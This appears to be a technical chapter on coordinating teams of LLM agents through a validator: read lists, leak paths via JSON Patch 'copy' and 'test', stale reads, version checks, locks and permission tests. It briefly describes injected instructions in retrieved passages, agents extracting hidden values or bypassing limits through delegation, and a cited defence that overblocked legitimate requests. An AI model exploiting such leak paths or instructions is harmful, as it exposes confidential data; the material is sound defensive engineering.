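As with state kept in a file, only the validator should be able to write to the database. Tools can return their results to the worker, which then proposes a patch. AISAC uses a similar separation for tools in general. Its planning agents are not connected to any tools in the execution graph, so nothing they write can directly trigger a tool call. The validator should build each view as a separate copy to protect the live state object.

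Actions outside the record also need to be checked before they are carried out. If a worker publishes a report and then proposes a patch saying so, rejecting the patch does not withdraw the report. In PatchBoard's household example, the system carries out an action only after accepting it.

Before each commit, the validator can also hash the current state and compare the result with the last hash in the log. If the two differ, something has changed the state without going through the validator. The check can then stop the run before other workers build on the altered state, but it can't reverse the change or identify what made it.

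## Limiting what each worker reads

A patch can pass every check and still be wrong because of something the worker read. Suppose the writer has drafted a report that gives 1931 as the opening date, and the verifier receives this draft along with the evidence. The verifier may assume from the draft that the question is already settled and mark c7 "supported", which its contract allows. Zhang and colleagues warn that later workers can build on such an error.

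A read list keeps the draft out of the verifier's view. It protects confidential fields, because a worker can't disclose a value it never received, even if a retrieved passage contains an instruction to do so. It also saves tokens, since every field in a view adds to the cost of the call.

In Bai and Cai's 46 cases, the share of accepted outputs with correct content rose from about 0.61 to between 0.78 and 0.80 when GPT-5-mini received only the fields on its read list. With the validator's checks added, runs that leaked private values fell to 0.1 per round. Because the quality figures cover only accepted outputs, the settings may have been graded on slightly different cases. Bai and Cai also note that a restricted view can't stop a worker from misusing or disclosing the fields on its read list.

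### How PatchBoard builds a view

Before each call, PatchBoard's validator builds a view using the role's read list and size limit. The view contains the fields the role needs, the part of the schema that applies to them, unresolved dependencies, and recent rejection reasons. If the permitted fields exceed the limit, the validator prioritizes active task fields, fields the schema requires, and recently changed objects.

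The validator replaces older or less important collections with summaries that keep each item's identifier and origin. The view also contains stable handles, names that a worker can use in a patch to request the full items. The validator can then add those items to a later view. In the fact-checking team, the verifier would therefore need permission to append to a list such as `/requests/-`.

Zhang and colleagues describe view building as deterministic but don't explain how the validator writes the summaries. A passage's title, date and length would be enough of a summary, and code can copy all three without an LLM.

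This Python function builds a simple view of the same kind:

```python
def build_view(state, read_list, wanted, limit):
    fields = leaves(state)
    view, handles = {}, []
    for path in wanted:
        if path not in fields or not may_read(path, read_list):
            continue
        size = len(path) + len(fields[path])
        if size <= limit:
            view[path] = fields[path]
            limit -= size
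        else:
            handles.append(path)
    return view, handles
```

`leaves` is the function from the state comparison, `may_read` applies the path-matching rules, and `wanted` lists the paths in order of priority. The permission check comes before the size check, so a forbidden path never becomes a handle. The code skips missing and forbidden paths in the same way, so the view doesn't reveal whether a hidden field exists. A full version would also reserve space for the handles and their descriptions.

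### The verifier's view of one claim

The verifier's read list contains `/evidence/**` and `/claims/*/text`, and its limit is 4,000 characters. Suppose the collector has stored three passages, one of them very long. The view for judging c7 could look like this:

```json
{
  "may_write": { "/claims/c7/status": ["supported", "refuted"] },
  "fields": {
    "/claims/c7/text": "The bridge opened in 1931.",
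    "/evidence/0": "City record: opened to traffic in 1933",
    "/evidence/1": "Harbour board minutes: first cars crossed in 1933"
  },
  "handles": {
    "/evidence/2": "Newspaper history of the port, 1958, 6200 characters"
  }
}
```

A passage's path can serve as its handle because the evidence array only grows at the end. The rest of the state stays out of the view for different reasons:

| Left out | Reason |
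|---|---|
| `/claims/c7/status` | An earlier verdict could sway the new one |
| `/claims/c12/replaces` | It would reveal that the extractor has already corrected c7 |
| `/report` | A draft may present the claim as fact |
| `/plan` | It directs the collector and is not evidence about the bridge |
| `/task` | It is not on the verifier's read list |
| Texts of other claims | The read list allows them, but this call concerns only c7 |
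| Full text of `/evidence/2` | It exceeds the size limit |

The first five rows follow from the contract and apply to every verifier. The last two apply only to this call. The verifier could request the newspaper history if the other passages left the date uncertain.

### What the budget test and the ablation found

Zhang and colleagues compared their limits of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 characters on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. The smallest limit worked best overall, because the larger ones used more tokens per completed task without improving success. They conclude that extra state can distract a worker without helping it decide.

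They also ran an ablation, removing one component at a time to measure its contribution. Removing view slicing, which limits each worker to a selected part of the state, lowered success by about as much as removing the patch and schema interface. These were the two largest drops in the ablation. Slicing applies both the read list and the size limit, so the ablation doesn't show how much each contributed.

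The results come from one model, Qwen-plus, on one kind of task. In the run for which Zhang and colleagues broke down token usage, schema fragments, views, handles and patch instructions together took 600 of 40,300 tokens. A worker choosing its next household action mainly needs the goal, the current observation and the available actions. A verifier comparing several long documents may need far more than 1,000 characters, room for perhaps two short paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues didn't test sizes below 1,000 characters, so the experiment doesn't show when a view becomes too small even for household tasks.

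In one set of tests, the choice of what to keep in an agent's context mattered much more than the context's length. *SKILL.state* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent a structured record of its progress. On simulated 100-step tasks with Gemini-3-Flash, the system reached an accuracy of 0.94 with about 65,000 tokens, while a baseline that also kept state reached 0.84 with 1.24 million. When a sliding window or automatic text compression was used instead to cut the context to the system's token budget, accuracy was only 0.18 to 0.22.

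### Observation confinement

Sterling gives a precise condition for a read restriction to work, called observation confinement. If two states look the same in a role's slice, the role's agent must behave the same in both. For a role r and any two states s₁ and s₂:

If project(s₁, r) = project(s₂, r), then α(project(s₁, r), ω) = α(project(s₂, r), ω)

Here project(s, r) is the part of state s that role r may see, and α is the agent, treated as a function that returns a proposed action. The symbol ω stands for everything else that affects the agent's choice, such as the LLM's responses, random numbers and the time. Holding ω fixed matters because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt, and that variation alone is not a leak.

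If two states differ only in `/report`, which says 1931 in one and is empty in the other, the verifier's slice is the same in both, so with the same ω it must propose the same patch. This follows directly from Sterling's definition of an agent as a function of its slice and ω, neither of which may carry other parts of the state. The condition therefore holds for a real system only if its developers built the agents to fit that definition.

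A tool can expose a worker to state outside its view. Suppose the verifier has a tool that searches the team's whole database. The tool returns the draft report in the first state but not in the second, so the verifier may reach different verdicts from identical views. Sterling rules this out in the formal model by allowing an agent to construct queries only from its slice and by keeping ω independent of the state. A running system must enforce the same restriction in code, for example by giving the tool access only to the paths on the caller's read list. A shared folder, or a conversation history carried over from another role, can cause the same problem.

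The selection of fields can also break the condition. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a verifier receives a small set of unresolved claims. Even if the verifier can't read statuses, it can infer that a claim is unresolved from the claim's presence in its view. This is harmless when the verifier's job is to resolve the claim. But the validator shouldn't use a confidential field's value to choose or order what appears in the view of a role that can't read that field.

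### Leaks through operations, messages and summaries

Hidden values can also leak through the mechanisms that handle patches. One example below is a reported database flaw, and the others come from analyzing how these mechanisms work.

Suppose the team adds a field with an informant's name, which only the collector may read. The writer may replace `/report`, and it returns this patch:

```json
[{ "op": "copy", "from": "/informants/0/name", "path": "/report" }]
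```

Comparing the changed leaves with the write list doesn't catch this leak, because the only changed leaf is `/report`. The validator also has to check the source.

SurrealDB, a database that accepts JSON Patch operations, had a flaw of this kind. According to GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-fpxg-5xmv-922m* (2026), a "copy" with an empty `from` duplicated the entire record, including fields the caller had no permission to read, into a field the caller chose. A source check must therefore refuse to copy a parent unless the caller may read everything inside it.

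Besides its read and write lists, Bai and Cai give each step a third list of the paths from which "copy", "move" and "test" may take a value. This list can't include paths outside the read list. In a test without an LLM, they submitted prepared patches that used hidden sources, and the validator rejected all of them.

A worker can most easily guess a hidden value with "test" when few values are possible. A status has only three possible values, so two guesses always reveal it. The validator should therefore refuse a "test" on a path the worker can't read before comparing values, so that right and wrong guesses get the same response.

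Invariants leak information in a similar way, and this is harder to prevent because they often have to use hidden fields. In Sterling's example of a shared $100,000 budget, suppose the meta-agent refuses an agent's request for $60,000 and then approves one for $55,000. If nothing else has changed, the agent can infer that at least $55,000 but less than $60,000 was left. Hiding this completely would mean giving up the budget rule. The system can limit the number of attempts, but a limit on consecutive invalid patches, like PatchBoard's, is weak because a worker can submit valid patches in between.

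The wording of a refusal can reveal even more. If an agent proposes to spend $60,000 and is told that the total would be $105,000, it can work out that $45,000 has already been spent. The agent only needs to know that its proposal is over budget, though an auditor may need the exact total.

Summaries can reveal information that a worker's read list is meant to hide, even through ordinary reads and writes. For example, a coordinator might read the whole state and write a short progress note for every role. If the note says that two verifiers have already rejected c7, the next verifier learns the earlier verdicts from a field it is allowed to read. Sterling's model permits this because one agent can see another's committed changes wherever their slices overlap.

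*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, describes a rule called scope non-expansion. An operation may keep or narrow the set of users and tasks for which information is available, but may not silently widen it. A summary of several records should therefore go only to roles that may read all of them. The simplest way to guarantee this is to make a separate summary for each role from the fields on its read list.

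The same limit has to apply to delegated work. If a verifier passes part of its work to another worker, Bai and Cai require every list in the second worker's contract to stay within the first worker's. Otherwise a worker could bypass its own read list by asking another worker with wider access.

### A leakage test on a live service

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a running service, MemClaw, enforced its read limits. MemClaw stores memories for groups of agents called fleets. A memory can be visible to one agent, to a fleet or to the whole tenant, which is the customer's account.

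The test used four fleets of six agents in one tenant. In each fleet, one agent stored two secrets, one for itself and one for its fleet. Each of the 24 agents then tried to find all eight secrets, for a total of 192 attempts. The rules allowed 28 of these and forbade 164. Each secret carried a unique marker, so the researchers could tell whether a response contained it.

| Way of reading | Forbidden attempts that returned the secret | Permitted attempts that missed it |
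|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning, filtered by fleet | 72 of 164 (43.9%) | 4 of 28 (14.3%) |
| Direct request by identifier, with a tenant-wide key | 164 of 164 | 0 of 28 |

The second row is not in itself a violation, though it looks worse, because a tenant-wide key is supposed to give access to the whole tenant. Margalit and colleagues tested the limits between fleets with keys tied to individual agents. An agent without permission to read across fleets requested another fleet's memory by its identifier and received it. The service had identified the agent correctly, but its code for direct requests checked only the tenant.

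The operator fixed this the next day. In a repeat test, agents without the permission failed in all 36 attempts to read across fleets, and agents with it succeeded in all 36. The service now answers a forbidden request as if the memory didn't exist.

The search figure is harder to interpret because 20 of the 164 forbidden attempts were by agents in the same fleet as the secret's owner, so they don't measure leakage between fleets. In a separate experiment on the same service, 80 searches across fleets returned nothing forbidden, so the rate evidently depends on the test. Margalit and colleagues also built the service and the testing tool, and they worked within a single tenant.

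PatchBoard's handles could have the same flaw as MemClaw, because a request for more information is also a read by identifier. If the validator checked the read list only when building the first view, anyone who learned a handle could use it to fetch a hidden field. The same check has to cover the first view, requests for more information, and every tool that searches the state.

### When a view omits something the worker needs

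The verifier's view of c7 doesn't show which bridge the article is about. The claim is "The bridge opened in 1931", and only `/task`, which the verifier doesn't read, identifies the subject as the harbour bridge. If the collector had also stored a passage about a railway bridge that opened in 1931, the verifier could reasonably mark the claim "supported". In Zhang and colleagues' example, the verifier does receive the task. The fact-checking team should either add `/task` to its verifier's read list, which would add a few words to each call, or require the extractor to name the bridge in every claim.

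A read list that is too narrow is harder to notice than a write list that is too narrow. The validator rejects a patch that writes outside its list and logs the reason, but a worker that wasn't shown a field it needed can return a valid patch with a plausible wrong answer, and nothing in the log shows a problem. Checks on the full state catch such an answer only if it also breaks an invariant.

Search can also omit information a worker needs. In MemClaw, 4 of 28 permitted searches missed the secret, and in the separate experiment, 3 of 120 searches within a fleet never returned the target fact. Margalit and colleagues attribute those three to ranking, because similar memories can push the right one out of the results. A view should therefore use exact paths to fetch fields the worker always needs, such as the claim's text, and use search only to choose among passages.

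Ding and colleagues warn that condensing records can remove the identifier or date that a later action depends on, even when the summary still does well on general tests of recall. The handle for the newspaper history describes it as a history of the port, so the verifier may not realise that the history mentions the bridge's opening. Asking for more material helps only if a worker has reason to suspect that something is missing, and each request delays the verdict until a later call.

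The worker also needs a way to report that its view is insufficient. A verifier that can choose only "supported" or "refuted" has to guess when the evidence is inconclusive. The verifier could instead leave the status unchanged and append a request to see more, or the team could add "unclear" as a permitted status. The writer shouldn't report "unclear" as a lack of evidence if the view omitted some passages, because those passages might settle the question.

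PatchBoard's log helps an auditor investigate a suspicious verdict. The auditor can replay the accepted patches up to the verifier's call, rebuild its view with the same code and check that the result matches the logged hash. They can then give the verifier the same claim with a wider view. If the verdict changes across repeated calls, the original view may have lacked something important, but the extra material could also be misleading the verifier. The auditor can distinguish these cases by comparing both verdicts with the full evidence.

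## Stale reads and rules that span several roles

A view can contain everything a worker needs and still be out of date by the time the worker answers. Suppose the validator builds the writer's view while c7 is "unverified". The verifier then marks c7 "refuted" before the writer returns a report that calls the opening date unconfirmed. Each role has changed only its own field, so both patches satisfy their contracts, but the report contradicts the record. The writer relied on a stale read, a value that changed after the worker read it.

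### A canary release on a bad image

*CoAgent* measured a case of this kind on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had left three services, including one called geo, running the wrong image (the packaged program that a service runs). Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for geo, a trial copy that would later take a small share of live traffic. The canary had to use the same image as geo.

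| Seconds | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 4.5 | A lists the services | A finds three wrong images, and no canary exists yet |
| 4.5 | B reads geo's image | B has the bad image |
| 6.1 | B creates the canary | The canary has the bad image |
| 8.2 | A repairs the three services | Geo has the right image, but the canary does not |

Both agents reported success. A's closing check listed the canary, but A judged it outside the incident. No alarm went off, because the canary had no running copies until the next release.

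If the agents had run one after the other, the canary would have ended up on the right image in either order. If A had run first, B would have copied the repaired image. If B had run first, A would have found that the canary was a fourth faulty service and repaired it. In database theory, a concurrent run is serializable if its outcome matches that of some one-at-a-time order, so this run was not serializable.

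Separate write lists would not have helped. A changed only existing services and B only created a new one, so their writes never overlapped.

### Write skew and cross-role invariants

Sterling's budget example fails for a similar reason. If the agents record their purchases of $45,000 and $60,000 in separate fields, neither overwrites the other, but the purchases together exceed the $100,000 limit. This is called write skew. Two workers change different parts of the state, and each change is valid alone, but together they break a rule that covers both parts. In the canary case, the rule is that the canary must have the same image as geo.

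Sterling calls an invariant local if one role's slice contains every field it mentions, and cross-cutting if no role's slice does. That role's worker can then enforce a local invariant, but relying on that worker alone is unsafe when other roles can write to the same fields. For example, the rule "the report agrees with the verdicts" is local to the writer, because the writer can read every status and write the report. But the verifier can break the rule by changing a verdict after the writer has finished.

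A rule in a contract is local to a role if only that role can write the fields the rule uses. If several roles can write them, the rule is a cross-role invariant, and something outside those roles has to check it.

Sterling also gives a test for rules that need coordination. A rule needs coordination if, from some valid state, either of two actions alone leaves the state valid but both together do not. A designer can apply this test to pairs of write entries before the first run.

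The remedies below run roughly from the least to the most that a system has to add.

### Testing the value a patch relies on

JSON Patch's "test" operation can state the value on which a change depends. The writer's patch could begin with one:

```json
[{ "op": "test", "path": "/claims/c7/status", "value": "unverified" },
 { "op": "replace", "path": "/report",
   "value": "The opening date could not be confirmed." }]
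```

The status is now "refuted", so the test fails and the old report stays in place. The writer can read statuses, so its contract allows the test.

A test protects only the values that the patch names. If the extractor creates c12 while the writer is working, the tests on existing claims still pass and the report omits c12. The patch could test all of `/claims`, but then it would have to contain a copy of every claim.

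Someone also has to decide which values to test, and workers are unreliable judges of which values they used. Khan had agents list the items they relied on at each step, and a human annotator rejected 49% of a sample of these claims. Tests based on such a list would often fail because an irrelevant value had changed. For simple cases, code can add a fixed test for each kind of patch.

### Checking the version of everything a worker read

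A version check covers the whole view without copying its values into the patch. The validator keeps a version number for each path, records the numbers when it builds a view, and compares them when the patch arrives. This Python code uses the log entry's number as the version:

```python
def mark(changed, versions, n):
    for path in changed:
        while path:
            versions[path] = n
            path = path.rpartition("/")[0]

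def stale(reads, versions):
    return [path for path, seen in reads.items()
            if versions.get(path, 0) != seen]
```

After each commit, `mark` gives the new version number to every changed leaf and all its parents, so a change to `/claims/c7/status` also changes the versions of `/claims/c7` and `/claims`. `stale` lists the paths that have changed since the worker read them.

Suppose the validator builds the writer's view after log entry 40, and entry 41 is the verdict on c7:

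| Path the writer read | Version in its view | Version when its patch arrives |
|---|---|---|
| `/task` | 0 | 0 |
| `/evidence` | 39 | 39 |
| `/claims` | 40 | 41 |

`stale` returns `/claims`, so the validator rejects the report and gives the writer a fresh view. Which versions the check includes determines what it can catch:

| Call in progress | Commit in the meantime | Version the check needs |
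|---|---|---|
| Writer reports on all claims | Verifier marks c7 "refuted" | `/claims/c7/status` |
| Writer reports on all claims | Extractor creates c12 | `/claims` |
| Verifier judges c7 | Collector adds a passage | `/evidence` |
| Verifier judges c7 | Another verifier judges c7 | `/claims/c7/status` |

The second and third rows require a version for the collection, because the new item did not exist at the time of the read. The canary case is similar. B's write at 6.1 seconds would pass a patch-by-patch check, since geo's image had not yet changed. The check could have stopped only A's repair at 8.2 seconds, and only if it covered the list of services.

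In the last row, neither verifier has read the status, because it isn't on their read list. The validator must therefore check the version of the field that a patch changes, as well as the versions of the fields the worker read.

A version check doesn't protect the budget in Sterling's example, because each agent sees only its own spending and so neither has read anything that the other changed.

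The version check can also miss workers that don't write. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan tested a system that checked versions only when an operation wrote something. In 3% of sessions, one agent read the first version of a support ticket and passed on its decision without writing to the shared state, and another agent then changed the ticket. The check covers these cases if workers hand over their decisions as patches.

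### Version checks on files: STORM

STORM, the system that Liu and colleagues built for teams of coding agents, checks versions of files. All engineers share one directory and use an editing tool that records which files each has read. With Sᵢ as the set of files that engineer i has read and the versions it saw, a write is valid if:

v_seen = v_current for every (file, v_seen) in Sᵢ

STORM rejects a write if the target file or any other file in Sᵢ has changed. The rejection contains the target's current content, the differences from the version the engineer read, and a list of other outdated files. The engineer can then revise its edit without rereading everything. Engineers also put a one-line comment above each block they change, giving their name and the block's purpose.

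Liu and colleagues compared this design with others on the 16 repositories of Commit0-Lite, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to four engineers:

| Method | Average pass rate per repository | Share of all tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| Shared directory with instructions | 65.4% | 24.0% |
| Git worktrees | 63.8% | 24.6% |
| STORM without the comments | 70.9% | 26.6% |
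| STORM | 82.5% | 46.2% |

The version check alone accounts for only part of the gain. Without the comments, STORM passed just two percentage points more of the tests than the worktrees did. No team had the comments without the version check, so the comparison can't show whether the comments would have worked alone.

STORM's advantage over worktrees was largest in repositories whose files depended heavily on each other, where STORM averaged 70.9% and worktrees 36.3%. But STORM also cost the most, at about $292 for the 16 repositories, compared with $212 for worktrees and $66 for a single agent. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM passed more tests in total than a single agent but had a lower average per repository.

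Many of STORM's remaining failures came after it had accepted the writes. In nearly all failed runs, several tasks had changed the same file. Each edit was based on current files, but that didn't ensure the edits worked together. Tracking whole files also causes false alarms, because two engineers' edits to different functions in one file still count as a conflict. In a structured record, field-level paths avoid many of these false alarms.

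### Version checks from request logs: S-Bus

S-Bus, Khan's server for shared state, uses an agent's web requests to infer what it has read, so the agent needs no extra code to declare its reads. When an agent fetches an item, the server logs the item's name and version. When the agent commits a change, the server compares its log with the current versions and refuses the change if any logged item has since changed. The agent then fetches the items again and retries.

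Khan tested this on data pipeline planning. Four agents each owned one component (ingestion, transformation, storage or monitoring) and read all four. The components really do depend on each other, since the storage design has to match the format that the transformation produces. With the check off, 590 of 639 commits relied on an outdated component, compared with none of 638 with it on.

The zero follows from the design, because the server rejects every commit it would count as stale. The 590 stale commits are more informative because they show how common stale reads become when agents work in step on linked parts. Khan did not measure whether those commits led to worse designs. Preventing them took about 15 rejections per trial, and each trial had only 16 commits.

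Retries can also run out. If a share c of attempts conflicts, and conflicts are independent, the chance of committing within K attempts is:

P = 1 − cᴷ

When agents all wrote to one item, Khan measured c at 0.650 with four agents and 0.856 with sixteen. At those rates, five attempts are enough 88% of the time with four agents, but only 54% with sixteen. (Khan gives 47% for sixteen, which doesn't match the formula.) Real conflicts tend to come in bursts, which lowers the chance of success further.

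A request log for a single step omits what an agent remembers from earlier steps. In one set of coding tasks, agents had fetched, in the same step, only 26.1% of the items they referred to. Keeping the log for the whole session covered 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used. Tracking reads is easier for a PatchBoard-style validator when each call starts afresh, because the validator built the worker's view. If a worker keeps its conversation between calls, the validator must also keep the versions from the worker's earlier views.

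A retry must also produce a new answer. Khan tried a wrapper that fetched the latest version of an item but kept the agent's existing text. The final state was as corrupted as with no check, because the server recorded a fresh read for an answer based on the old value.

A team doesn't need special software for these checks. Khan ran the same kind of test on S-Bus, PostgreSQL and Redis, and none of them accepted an outdated write in 472,750 attempts, 427,308 of which involved a conflict.

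### Reserving items with locks

A version check detects a conflict after the worker has finished, when the LLM call is already paid for. A lock prevents the conflict by making other workers wait. In two-phase locking, the classical method, a worker locks each item before reading or writing it and holds all its locks until it finishes.

*CoAgent* tried this on the canary case. Both agents began by reading widely. B then needed to add a service to the list that A had locked, and A needed to change the image that B had locked. After about 16 seconds they deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The system cancelled and restarted B, and the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 when the agents ran one after the other.

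These agents took locks as they discovered what they needed. A validator has a worker's view and write list before the call, so it can avoid this kind of deadlock by reserving everything at once or postponing the call. Khan's *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* tests a similar design, which takes the lock before the agent reads and drops the operation if the lock is unavailable. Khan recommends this design where a wasted LLM call is worse than a missed contribution.

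The fact-checking team only needs to reserve `/claims/c7/status` for one verifier, so that a second verifier doesn't use a call on the same claim. Locking `/evidence` as well would make the collector wait for every verdict. The reservation needs a time limit in case the verifier crashes, and the validator should reject a patch that arrives after the limit.

### One component that checks the rules

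These methods enforce the budget only if the agents also read or lock a shared total. The direct fix is to have one component check the rule against the whole state, as the validator's invariant step and Sterling's meta-agent do.

According to Sterling's theorem, a run that starts in a valid state reaches only valid states, whatever the agents propose and in whatever order. The proof shows that every step keeps the state valid. Calling an agent, rejecting a proposal and sending one to a human reviewer all leave the shared state unchanged. Only an approval changes it, and the meta-agent approves a proposal only after checking that the resulting state would satisfy every invariant. Those invariants include the cross-cutting ones, so write skew can't occur.

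The model takes an agent's slice from the current state, calls the agent and decides on its proposal before calling the next one, which prevents stale reads but also rules out parallel work. A team that queues patches from parallel workers keeps only the guarantee about invariants. Sterling's invariants check only the resulting state, so they can't detect that a worker relied on an old value unless the result breaks a rule.

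The outdated report on c7 does break a rule, but code can't easily detect this because the verdict is in prose. The writer could return a list of the statuses it used, such as `{"c7": "refuted"}`, and an invariant could compare that list with the record. But if this invariant had to hold after every change, the validator would reject any later correction of a verdict, because the report would no longer match the record. It's better to check this rule when the team publishes the report.

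### Notifying the agent

A rejected worker usually starts over, even if only a small part of its work was wrong. *CoAgent* also ran the canary case with abort-and-retry, which checks versions when an agent finishes its task. B had begun by surveying the cluster, so each of A's three repairs counted as a conflict. B discarded about 32 seconds of work, although only the canary's image needed to change.

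*CoAgent*'s own method tells the agent what has changed and lets it repair its plan:

1. The system gives the agents a fixed order at the start. The result should match a run in that order.
2. When an agent reads an item, it gets the value left by the agents before it, without changes from those after it.
3. Writes take effect immediately, but each tool first saves what it needs to undo them. If a write arrives too late for its place in the order, the system undoes later agents' writes where necessary and restores the right sequence.
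4. If an earlier agent changes something that a later one has read, the later agent receives the new value. It decides whether its plan still holds and corrects the affected steps.

An action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, waits until all earlier agents have finished.

The fixed order prevents endless corrections. Suppose one agent sets x to half of y while another sets y to half of x. If each were notified of the other's writes, both would keep recalculating. With a fixed order, only the later agent recalculates, and only once.

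In the canary case, B learned of the new image, reread it and corrected the canary with one call, 6.4 seconds after A's repair. Across ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten trials each, the methods compared as follows, with speed and tokens relative to running the agents one after the other:

| Method | Canary case | Speed, ten pairs | Tokens, ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 s, correct | 1× | 1× |
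| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong | About 1.5× | About 1× |
| Locks | 53.1 s, correct | 1.04× | More than 1× |
| Abort and retry | 63.7 s, correct | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| Notification | 32.8 s, correct | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended in a correct state. Locks and abort-and-retry raised that share sharply, but locks averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial and abort-and-retry averaged 0.95 aborts. With notification, correctness was within about 5% of that achieved by running the agents one after the other. In 5 of the 100 notification trials, the agent received the notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The method's guarantee holds only if agents judge this correctly, whereas a version check needs no judgement from the worker.

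It also assumes that every tool declares what it reads and writes, and how to undo its changes. A separate agent can build such tools during the work. Agents with tools built this way passed 63 of 71 cluster-repair tasks, while agents using an ordinary command line passed 45. That experiment had no competing agents, so it didn't test the notifications.

A record behind a validator doesn't need most of the undo machinery, because nothing changes until the validator commits a patch. It is still useful to ask the worker for a revision, as STORM does with files. The validator can return the rejected patch with the changed values that the worker is allowed to read.

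### When fresh reads did not help

Checking for outdated reads made no difference in Khan's experiment with separate items. Four agents worked on the same software problem: a database-layer specialist, a query specialist, a test writer and a reviewer. Every trial received the LLM judge's top rating, so the experiment could not have shown a benefit from the check.

The workloads probably explain much of the difference from *CoAgent*. Khan's agents made complementary contributions, and a patch to the query code can make sense even if the agent that wrote it saw an older version of the tests. In *CoAgent*, the original benchmark tasks never compete for the same object, so the researchers wrote a second task to collide with each one. One outdated value then made the final state wrong. The measures also differed. A canary on the wrong image fails an exact rule, but a judge looking for contradictions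 might consider the same result coherent.

Fresh reads can do harm when every agent writes to the same item. Khan compared teams in which every member read the latest text with teams in which one member worked from an old copy. The judge rated 40.6% of the fresh teams' results as corrupted, compared with 29.1% for the teams with an old copy. Khan's explanation is that agents with the same current text proposed the same next step, while the agent with the old copy worked on something else.

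Contradictions also became more common with version checks in the earlier test with one shared portfolio or patient record, because retries raised the share of attempts that agents committed from 25% to 53%. A retry gives an agent the current answer, but the agent may still add its own beside it. Merging by LLM is not a dependable alternative. When Khan had a model merge the same 45 pairs of conflicting changes twice, the two results differed substantially in two thirds of cases.

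### Choosing a remedy

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 5* (Meiklejohn, 2026) applies the CALM theorem, a result from distributed computing, to teams of agents. Agents can work independently and still reach a consistent result if they only ever add information, but they have to coordinate if they revise or withdraw it.

Appending to a list meets this condition only if later additions cannot make an earlier conclusion wrong. A new entry in a list of purchases can push the total over budget, and a new passage from the collector can overturn a verdict, even though purchases and passages are only ever added.

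| Situation | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Workers add items, and no later item can invalidate a conclusion | None |
| A patch depends on one or two known values | A "test" operation |
| A patch depends on much of the view, and conflicts are rare | A version check |
| Several workers might spend an expensive call on one item | A reservation before the call |
| A rule covers fields that several roles write | An invariant, alongside any other remedy |
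| Long-running agents act on a live system | Notification, with a fixed order and undo |
| Workers give competing answers to one question | A single owner for the answer |

In the fact-checking team, the collector needs no check. Each verifier reserves its claim, and the writer's patch gets a version check on `/claims`. If a passage arrives while a verifier is working, the validator can accept the verdict, record which version of the evidence it used, and start another check of that claim. This takes one extra call, but the verifier doesn't have to start over each time the collector finds something.

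## Testing the separation and measuring its effect

A test can show that the extractor cannot erase the verdict on c7, but only a comparison of whole runs can show whether the team writes better reports as a result. The code tests come first because they are cheaper. The first three need no LLM calls, and developers can repeat them whenever someone edits a contract or the validator.

### Every role, operation and path

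The first test submits every operation to every kind of path in the name of every role. It needs a small test state with one claim, one passage and a plan, and these 14 paths:

- the empty path, `/claims`, `/claims/c7` and `/evidence`, which have other fields below them
- `/task`, `/plan`, `/report`, and the text, status and `replaces` fields of c7
- the array positions `/plan/0`, `/evidence/0` and `/evidence/-`
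- `/claims/c99`, a claim that doesn't exist yet

Five roles, 14 paths and the five JSON Patch operations that can change a document give 350 combinations. Under the team's contracts, exactly five of them should succeed:

```python
from itertools import product

CHANGES = ["add", "replace", "remove", "move", "copy"]
ALLOWED = {
    ("planner", "replace", "/plan"),
    ("collector", "add", "/evidence/-"),
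    ("extractor", "add", "/claims/c99"),
    ("verifier", "replace", "/claims/c7/status"),
    ("writer", "replace", "/report"),
}

def check_table(submit, roles, paths):
    wrong = []
    for case in product(roles, CHANGES, paths):
        outcome = submit(*case)
        expected = ({"committed"} if case in ALLOWED
                    else {"syntax", "write list"})
        if outcome not in expected:
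            wrong.append((case, outcome))
    return wrong
```

The function `submit` builds a patch, sends it to the validator with a fresh copy of the test state, and returns either "committed" or the stage that rejected the patch. The patch must contain a value that the schema accepts. If the test had the extractor set the status of c7 to "x", the schema check would reject the patch even if the permission check were broken. Comparing the stage as well as the result reveals when the wrong check rejected the patch.

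A person should write `ALLOWED` by hand, based on the division of the state. If a program generated it from the contracts, the test would miss any mistake in them. Suppose someone mistakenly gives the extractor permission to replace `/claims/*/status`. `check_table` then returns one case, the extractor's "replace" at `/claims/c7/status`, with the outcome "committed". Making this mistake on purpose is a quick way to check whether the test works.

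The "test" operation needs its own table, because permission to use it depends on the read list. For a path that the role can't read, the table should include a right guess and a wrong guess at the value, and both should get identical responses. The tests should also vary the source, because varying only the target path would not catch a validator that accepts patches with hidden sources. A validator that checked only workflow stages and target paths accepted eight of Bai and Cai's nine prepared patches of this kind.

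The five permitted cases matter as much as the 345 forbidden ones, because a validator that rejected everything would handle all the forbidden ones correctly. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports such overblocking. Attacks on tool-using models succeeded in 18.5% of trials without a defence and in none of 750 with the full defence, but it also blocked every legitimate privileged request that came from a user or a tool.

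### Generated patches

A fixed table covers only the paths that its author thought of. A generator can combine awkward paths, operations and values into thousands of patches, and the validator can process them in seconds. These examples are for the extractor, and the validator should reject all of them:

| Extractor's patch | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Add an object at `/claims/c7` | The verdict on c7 disappears |
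| Add an object at the empty path | The whole record changes |
| Add a claim at `/claims/*` | A claim named "*" appears |
| Add a claim at `/claims/-` | A claim named "-" appears |
| Add a claim at `/claims~1c99` | A member named "claims/c99" appears at the top level |
| Add `/claims/c99` with the status "supported" | A new claim has a verdict that no verifier reached |

The escaped slash in `/claims~1c99` catches a permission check that decodes the path before splitting it and so takes it for `/claims/c99`.

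The test must decide whether a result is acceptable without using the validator's own path matcher, or both could share the same error. It can use the function `changes`, which lists the leaves that differ between two states:

```python
import re

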